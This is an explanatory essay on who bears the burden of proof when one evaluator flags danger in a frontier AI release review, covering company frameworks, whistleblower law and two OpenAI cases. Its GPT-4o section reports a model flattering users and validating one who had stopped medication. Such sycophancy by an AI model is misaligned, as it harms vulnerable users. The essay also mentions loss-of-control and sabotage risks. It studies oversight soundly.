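# Who bears the burden of proof when one evaluator flags danger

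## What does it mean to carry the burden of proof in a safety review?

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it conducts a safety review. Automated tests, employees and outside experts check for dangerous abilities, and someone with authority then decides whether to release the model. A lone alarm occurs when one evaluator, or a small minority, judges the model dangerous and the others do not. The burden of proof determines who must then show what, and who loses if the evidence stays unclear.

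With AI models, the answer often does stay unclear. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised to write a formal argument about the dangers of misaligned goals once a model crossed its capability threshold for automated AI research. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Anyone who had to prove that such a model was over the threshold would probably fail, and anyone who had to prove it was under might fail too, so the choice of who bears the burden in a case like this largely decides the result.

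### Two burdens in a courtroom

Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a page of legal guidance, opens with a 2005 remark by the US Supreme Court that "burden of proof" is among the slipperiest legal terms because it has historically covered two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for the court to consider a claim at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and the Court defined it as "which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced".

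Suppose a customer slips in a shop and sues. She has to produce some evidence, such as a photograph of a wet floor or a witness. If she brings none, the judge can end the case before a jury considers it. If she brings some, the shop may have to answer with its own, and this burden of production can pass back and forth several times. The burden of persuasion generally stays with her, so the shop wins if the jurors find the two stories equally likely.

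The amount of proof required matters as well as who must provide it. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff needs only to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some questions require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The same evidence might therefore be enough to win damages but not to convict.

Who bears the burden of persuasion is a choice. In Michigan, a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to benefit claims under two laws, one for miners with black lung disease and one for dock workers. Under this rule, the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), so claimants with evenly balanced evidence then lost.

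In a safety review, an evaluator who carries only the burden of production has to provide a transcript, a test result or a line of reasoning that others can examine. The evaluator doesn't have to convince anyone unless they also carry the burden of persuasion.

### Record, escalate, hold

When one evaluator raises an alarm, a company has three decisions to make: whether to record the alarm, whether to escalate it, and whether to hold the release because of it. The company can put the burden of proof in a different place for each decision, but people who ask whether a lone alarm "needs proof" tend to treat the three as one.

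Recording a concern takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to demand much from the person who raises it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. The company documents each report and its findings, and updates its board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it has substantiated them. A policy breach is narrower than a judgment that a model is dangerous, but a company could handle reports of both in the same way.

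Escalation means sending a disputed judgment to someone with more authority, who must decide it. The burden on the evaluator can vary widely. A company might require the evaluator to convince a team leader before anyone higher up hears of the matter, or it might require only a page of reasons. Under escalation by default, the warning goes to the decision-maker automatically, and the evaluator doesn't first have to convince anyone in between.

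A hold is a temporary stop on a release while someone examines the alarm. It takes time and money, and the people who want to proceed will resist it most. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused work on its Astra model after finding only that the model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, when the company had more evidence, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

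A veto lets one person or body stop a decision, and nobody can overrule them. A hold differs because someone with authority can always lift it. Escalation by itself stops nothing, since the person at the top may hear the alarm and launch anyway.

So "justify or escalate" involves several decisions, and each can carry a different burden. A company could record any alarm on request, which places no burden on the evaluator. It could escalate any alarm that comes with written reasons, which places a burden of production on the evaluator. And it could hold a release only if its head of safety thinks the danger is more likely than not, which places a burden of persuasion on the evaluator.

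### From the first test to the system card

Release steps differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one version in detail. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, so some of what follows may change.

OpenAI tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It runs automated tests on every covered model, and each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. One analyst can end up raising an alarm alone if they think a test has understated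 the model's abilities, or if they read a borderline score as a warning and their colleagues see noise. Who runs this work at OpenAI is disputed. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

OpenAI's test results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which can include work by a red team, people who deliberately attack or probe a system to find how it can fail or be misused. By OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers speaking 45 languages before launching GPT-4o in 2024. Some staff later criticised the testing for that release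 as hurried. A group of that size will rarely be unanimous. Outside organisations working inside OpenAI can also disagree. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards they plan, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether these are good enough. The group can say it is confident and recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so may overrule a member who disagrees with the rest.

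The burden of proof changes sides between these two stages. When the group assesses whether the model is dangerous, it may recommend no further action if the automated scores stayed below their thresholds, so in practice a worried tester has to give it a reason to look further. When it assesses whether the safeguards suffice, it has to be *confident* before it recommends release, so doubt counts against the launch. If a tester raised two equally uncertain alarms, one about the model's ability and one about its safeguards, the tester would have to prove the first and the launch team would have to disprove the second.

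OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The company's leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The group therefore has no veto, and if no other body objects, it is in the same position as a single evaluator who flags danger. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

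For major releases, OpenAI publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, usually in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It also promises to include any other context that was decisive for the release, but it need not mention an objection that changed nothing. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits, so someone who had no part in the review can also raise an alarm late.

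Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then receive the draft and the criticism and make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, usually receive both after the decision.

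### Two policies for a lone alarm

One policy requires the evaluator to convince colleagues or a manager that the alarm has merit before it goes any further, while the other escalates alarms by default.

The case for requiring people to justify an alarm starts with how many people can raise one. Suppose 100 red-teamers each wrongly flag 2 per cent of safe models. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them flags a given safe model is about 87 per cent. Executives who receive an alarm with nearly every release will learn to skim them and may miss a real one. Colleagues who know the tests are also better placed than a chief executive to spot a misread result, and engineers cannot fix a danger that nobody has described. Moreover, no amount of testing proves that a model will never do something terrible, so if a bare objection were enough to make the launch team prove safety,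 the team could never finish. Asking the person who makes a claim to support it is the ordinary rule in argument and in court, and it at least gives everyone something definite to check.

The case for escalation by default is that, without it, an evaluator who raises an alarm alone must first convince the people who disagreed. Some of the best warnings come from experience that is hard to put in writing quickly, and engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 recalled that managers wanted proof it would fail. Reading a disputed judgment takes a senior person perhaps an hour, which is little compared with harms that OpenAI counts in thousands of lives. The person who will answer for the decision also ought to know that someone objected. The companies have accepted, in principle, that developers should make the case for safety. Anthropic recommends that the whole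 industry present a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe, though it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, as something to build towards. If the developer has to make that argument, an unanswered alarm is a gap that whoever approves the argument needs to see.

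### One tester against four

In a hypothetical case, five biosecurity testers have to judge whether a new model gives a novice real help towards making a known biological weapon, which is roughly OpenAI's lower threshold in that field. Four find it little better than a search engine. The fifth, who has spent years training beginners in a laboratory, reports that in 3 of her 40 sessions the model caught the sort of mistake that usually defeats a novice and explained how to fix it. Her colleagues repeat the sessions, see this happen once, and suspect that she supplied the expertise herself through the way she phrased her questions. The launch is six days away. More testing would take three weeks and leave the experts just as divided.

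| Rule | What the tester has to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Justify to colleagues first | Win over at least two of the four | She fails. The model launches on time, and her view survives only if someone recorded it |
| Justify to the safety group, with evidence only | Hand over her transcripts and reasons | The group has to consider them. It may order more tests or let the launch go ahead |
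| Escalate by default, no hold | State her disagreement | The chief executive decides within six days, knowing of it |
| Escalate by default, with a hold; she carries the burden of persuasion | State her disagreement, then convince the chief executive | After three weeks the doubt remains, and the model launches about two weeks behind schedule, without extra safeguards |
| Escalate by default, with a hold; the launch team carries the burden of persuasion | State her disagreement | After three weeks the doubt remains, and the model does not launch without stronger biological safeguards |
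| Veto | Refuse to agree | The model does not launch until she changes her mind |

Her evidence is the same in every row. For the first three weeks, the two rules with a hold also lead to the same delay, the same tests, and the same disagreement among experts. They differ only at the end, in which side loses a tie. A company that announced "we escalate every alarm and pause while we look into it" would therefore not have told its testers which of the two rules it had adopted.

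## What do AI companies' rules and the law do with one reviewer's objection?

If the biosecurity tester in that example worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, she could put her objection in writing and it might reach the chief executive, but she could not hold up the release. California law would probably bar her employer from punishing her for speaking up, though it would not require the company to prove her wrong before launching.

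### How an objection travels at OpenAI

Her objection would first have to get into a document. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI staff compile the automated test scores into a Capabilities Report, together with any "noteworthy observations" that bear on how to read them. If the staff find her three worrying sessions noteworthy, the Safety Advisory Group will see them. OpenAI has no stated rule for what happens if the staff don't find them noteworthy. So she carries a burden of production, and she may have to satisfy the colleagues who disagreed with her.

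If she instead sits on the Safety Advisory Group while it judges the safeguards, she can slow the launch only if the group asks for further evaluation or finds the safeguards insufficient. The framework doesn't require a vote or unanimity. The chair settles the group's position, so a chair who disagrees with her can report that the group is confident even though one member is not. The chair could also side with her against everyone else, so a lone alarm from the chair counts for much more than one from an ordinary member.

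OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The group also promises to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, and the others could cite that promise to argue against three more weeks of testing.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not promise to record a minority opinion. The chief executive could therefore receive a recommendation to launch without learning that a member had opposed it.

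The clause that denies the group a "filibuster" is sensible because, if leadership had to wait for the group, members could block a release by never finishing their review, a veto nobody meant to give them. But the clause also applies when the group is slow because it honestly can't decide. Leadership may then go ahead on its own judgment, and the framework does not require it to explain its decision to the dissenting member.

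The board can reverse leadership's decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But a split recommendation doesn't go to the board automatically, so a director has to hear about the disagreement some other way. A reversal is also less effective after launch than before it, because the company can withdraw a model but can't take back what users have already learned from it.

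An employee outside the group can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework, or a concern about how the company is implementing it. OpenAI says it will track and investigate possible noncompliance and take corrective action if it substantiates a report. This process suits our tester less well than someone who saw a colleague skip a test, because her complaint is that everyone followed the procedure and reached the wrong answer.

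She might have more success after the launch. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards suffice. Reasonable evidence is a much lower standard than proof. The framework also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a change in the company's understanding of a model's safety, though it is unclear whether an ordinary employee can start that process.

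### What changed in May 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach. The new document helps an objector mainly by lowering the amount of harm she has to point to. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. A tester who feared an attack that might kill 200 people could cite the new document but would struggle to fit her case under the old one.

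The newer document covers a wider range of dangers too. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion. It also covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Someone worried about manipulation still faces an obstacle, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before it.

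The people who want to launch now also have to justify doing so. OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and to naming foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If the company wrote that its model was acceptable because novices would still get stuck on laboratory work, our tester's three sessions would directly contradict that, and she could object without having to make a full case that the model is dangerous. If she found stronger evidence after a release in the EU, OpenAI would have to update its report once it had reasonable grounds to think the justification had been "materially undermined".

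The new document barely changes who holds decision-making power. For details on who approves a release, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the filibuster clause. The document adds only that the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversees these risks for EU purposes. A second board could therefore hear a dissenting reviewer's objection, but still no rule requires that it be sent to either board.

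These rules may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described growing risks from more capable models. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the same day that its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra.

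### Anthropic sends the criticism along

At Anthropic, an objection can reach the people who decide even if it doesn't persuade the people who write the risk report. Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence in each draft. Their criticism is sent with the report to the two executives who decide, and then to the board and the trust. Of the two companies' written rules, this comes closest to escalating objections by default.

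Anthropic does not specify whether the decision-makers see each comment in the writer's own words or in a summary, which could make a sharp objection sound mild. No one is required to answer the comments, either.

Timing is a bigger problem, because risk reports are published on a regular schedule rather than with each model release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis, but the feedback procedure applies only to the regular reports. If a researcher objects to next week's launch, the board may not read her criticism until months later. Until then, her best route is probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

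The policy has no rule for breaking a tie between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Read literally, it lets either of them block approval by withholding consent. In practice, the officer would need some courage to use that power, because the officer is a designated member of staff at the company the chief executive runs.

At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by one of the company's own models, in a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The company does not promise to publish feedback from its human staff.

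The burden of proof at Anthropic has changed over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A 2024 revision required an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, so doubt counted against the launch, at least on paper.

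Since Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, its response to an objection depends partly on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as long as it needs to. If all its rivals with such models can make strong arguments of their own, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it doesn't promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. The same objection, with the same evidence, could therefore stop a release when Anthropic is ahead but not when a careless competitor is level with it. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument about the industry, but it makes what a reviewer has to prove depend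 on other companies.

One clause gives Anthropic's board and the trust each a veto. If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, but justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk, both must explicitly approve the risk report.

Staff can also report breaches of the policy itself. Reports can go to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if they concern that officer's conduct. The board's quarterly update covers every report, so an employee needs no proof for directors to hear of one eventually. Directors hear promptly only about substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk.

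In March 2026 Anthropic posted a new version of its reporting policy, with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, says the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. On AIWI's reading, research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel. Our tester would have the same difficulty as at OpenAI, because a disputed judgment about danger is not in itself a breach of anything.

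### Four other developers

The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* deal mainly with thresholds and safeguards, and much less with a lone reviewer's objection. Companies replace these documents often, so later editions may differ.

| Company, 2025 edition | Is dissent recorded? | Who hears it? | Can one objection hold a release? |
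|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No specific rule | Governance bodies that review the case for safety | No, though a model that reaches a critical capability level waits until such a body accepts the case |
| Meta | No specific rule | The leadership team that decides on release | No, though the team can ask for more testing |
| Microsoft | Through the company's general channel for concerns, anonymously if the employee prefers | The staff who run that channel; executive officers or their delegates decide on release | No |
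| xAI | No specific rule | Government agencies, if the threat to public safety is imminent | No |

Of the four rules, Google DeepMind's demands the most of the launch team, because a group of senior people must find the safety case adequate before general release. But it applies only once a model has reached a critical level, so a reviewer who thinks her colleagues have wrongly placed a model below that level can't rely on it. NASA, by comparison, has a formal procedure for taking a dissent up the chain of command.

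### Would vetoes help?

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that OpenAI should release a model only if its Safety Advisory Group, its leadership and its board all agree. At present, a chief executive under commercial pressure can overrule the advisory group, and the board may find out too late to intervene.

Giving several bodies a veto catches more dangerous models than relying on one. Suppose each of three bodies would catch 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block 5 per cent of safe ones. If they make their mistakes independently and each has a veto, together they catch about 94 per cent of the dangerous models. They also block about 14 per cent of the safe ones, which is a real drawback but arguably worth accepting if the harm from a dangerous model is large enough.

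The usual reply is that a veto changes who gets appointed. A chief executive risks little by appointing a stubborn critic to a panel that only gives advice. If the same critic could stop the company's most important product, the chief executive would have a strong reason to choose someone easier. In the example, if each of the three bodies catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models after the new appointments, together they catch about 66 per cent, barely more than one of the original bodies caught alone. Even that figure is optimistic, because bodies that read the same report will tend to miss the same things.

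OpenAI's appointment rules make this reply hard to dismiss. Leadership picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group and decides each year whether they stay, so if members had vetoes, leadership could wait for the next yearly decision to remove anyone who used one inconveniently. But leadership can already choose agreeable advisers, and an independent adviser without a veto may achieve nothing. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to vetoes for people the chief executive appoints than to vetoes in general.

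Anthropic's board and trust are a better test, because the trust elects most of the board and the chief executive does not pick either body alone. A veto there could remain independent of the chief executive. But it would belong to the body as a whole, so a single worried member would still have to persuade the others. Giving every reviewer a veto would be far more drastic. In the earlier example, most safe models are wrongly flagged by at least one of the 100 red-teamers, so almost nothing would be released.

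### California protects the person who objects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The act limits what a company can do to an employee who reports a danger and requires the larger companies to pass on her report, but it gives her no power to hold a release.

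The law protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Our biosecurity tester would very likely qualify if the company employed her. An outside red-teamer would not, since the section covers only employees. An engineer in another department who noticed something alarming would not qualify either, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law.

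To be protected, the reviewer needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires the model to do one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

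She needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she does not have to be right. Her transcripts, her experience training beginners and a description of how a novice could use the model's advice would give her a respectable case, even though four colleagues read the evidence differently. Unease alone would probably not be enough. The requirement that the danger be "specific and substantial" may be harder to meet, because a company could argue that catching a mistake in 3 of 40 sessions falls far short of a substantial danger of mass casualties.

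SB 53 protects a reviewer's disclosures to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not to a newspaper. She may not be "disclosing" anything if she tells managers about test results they have already seen. However, in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held under the general whistleblower law that a report can count even if the recipient already knows. A court might well read SB 53 the same way.

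Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. This channel requires good faith rather than reasonable cause, so the employee must sincerely believe in the danger, but the law does not test how solid her grounds are. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except with anyone accused in a report. One employee's concern can therefore reach the directors without a manager's agreement, but if the launch is six days away, it may reach them too late.

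The burden of proof appears explicitly only in lawsuits over retaliation. Suppose the company fires our tester a month after her report and she sues. She must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report was a contributing factor. If she does, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the jurors accept her part of the case but think it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway because of a reorganisation, the company would win on that point in an ordinary dispute. Under SB 53 it loses, because 60 per cent is not clear and convincing.

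California therefore places a heavy burden of persuasion on developers to show why they fired someone, but no comparable burden to show that their models are safe. The closest requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to do this. If OpenAI released a model without the written justification it promises in that framework, an employee who reported the omission would be reporting a violation of law, which is much easier to establish than a danger. Anthropic handles its SB 53 obligations in separate documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the Act.

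### European rules start from a breach of law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. The information can include reasonable suspicions, and it can concern a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. The directive also covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and job applicants.

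Our tester would have to present her worry as a breach of the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. She could argue that the company's assessment was inadequate because it ignored her evidence. That argument would be weaker if the company had considered the evidence and disagreed with her. California's wording suits her better because it covers danger as well as illegality.

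If her employer punishes her, though, she has less to prove under EU law. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. In California, she would have to show that connection herself before the burden shifted to her employer. EU employers with 50 or more workers must generally also run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

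The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers in more detail how companies should make decisions. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This puts a burden of persuasion on those who want to launch, although the company itself judges whether they have met it.

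The code also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its indicators of such a culture include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, staff feeling comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. The sample framework that METR (2025) drafted for companies following the code has a separate heading for the subject. However, a company could satisfy these indicators while overruling every objection it received.

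### New York and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments set its start date at 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature originally passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A lone reviewer could have cited that rule as a reason to stop. The amendments removed it and brought the Act closer to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

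Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law sets no minimum number of potential deaths and covers many individual contractors, so some AI testers may have broader protection in New York than under SB 53.

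US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. As introduced, the bill covers contractors as well as employees and lets them file retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor. Its definition of a violation includes failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An overruled tester could therefore invoke the bill without identifying a broken rule, as long as she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately to such a danger.

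## What has happened when AI company staff raised an alarm and were overruled?

Enough detail has become public to follow two cases in which OpenAI overruled people who had raised an alarm. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some testers felt something was wrong with it. It withdrew the update within days. In June 2025, it decided not to tell the police about a user whose violent chats had worried some staff. That user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

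The Tumbler Ridge decision concerned reporting a user, not releasing a model, so it is only a partial guide to how safety reviews work. But in both cases some staff had a suspicion they could not fully support, and the company held them to a standard they could not meet.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of real users try a new version and the company compares their reactions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the *New York Times*. Four of the employees said users preferred one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

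HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk with a model at length and judge how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gave the company's account of the evidence it had when it launched the model.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
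| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in long, open-ended conversations | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. Yet avoiding it was part of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models.

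OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Framing the choice this way put the burden of persuasion on the testers. The launch would go ahead unless they could outweigh all the other evidence, and they had little to offer except a feeling. If OpenAI had instead asked whether it understood the model well enough to release it while some of its own designers were uneasy, the launch team would have had to account for that unease.

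Escalation by default would probably have changed nothing here, because the decision-makers already knew about the objection. A hold might have helped. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and sets of test questions were publicly available, so OpenAI could perhaps have run one within a few days, if someone had first guessed that they should check for sycophancy.

The good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win users' approval was likely to win it in the test even if its answers were bad for them, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence likely to expose the problem.

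### Had the testers named the danger?

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. If the company had considered only objections that identified a specific danger, it would have dismissed these testers' concerns, even though the testers were right.

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remembered a clearer warning. They said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three of the employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

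Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but reported only that the model felt off. In that case the testers had a better argument than the one they formally made, and a manager might have learned it by asking what exactly worried them. A rule requiring specific reasons would have excluded a correct alarm on OpenAI's account, but might have made the alarm more convincing on the employees' account.

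The decision to launch wasn't obviously foolish. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) estimated that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He pointed out that models often feel odd, and that testers can struggle to say what is off or whether they are imagining it.

Lambert also quoted Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who has said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That fits the GPT-4o case well, although people may mostly remember the anecdotes that turned out to be right.

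### Four days in public

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Some other replies were more worrying. When a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

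A few days of public use exposed a problem that all of OpenAI's measurements had missed. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version had the same fault to a lesser degree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that one of these was the version OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by restoring an older one.

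The *New York Times* also identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine went into hospital. An update that was public for four days can't account for all of these cases, but they suggest that excessive validation can harm users.

OpenAI then changed its review rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

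Under these rules, a tester's feeling can now stop a launch. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must share the feeling or who decides whether it is strong enough, so a lone tester would still have to persuade someone. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

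### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the chats, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

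OpenAI's policy was to go to the police only if there was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company concluded that these chats did not meet that test and banned the account without contacting the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. No one can know whether a call to the police eight months earlier would have prevented any of this.

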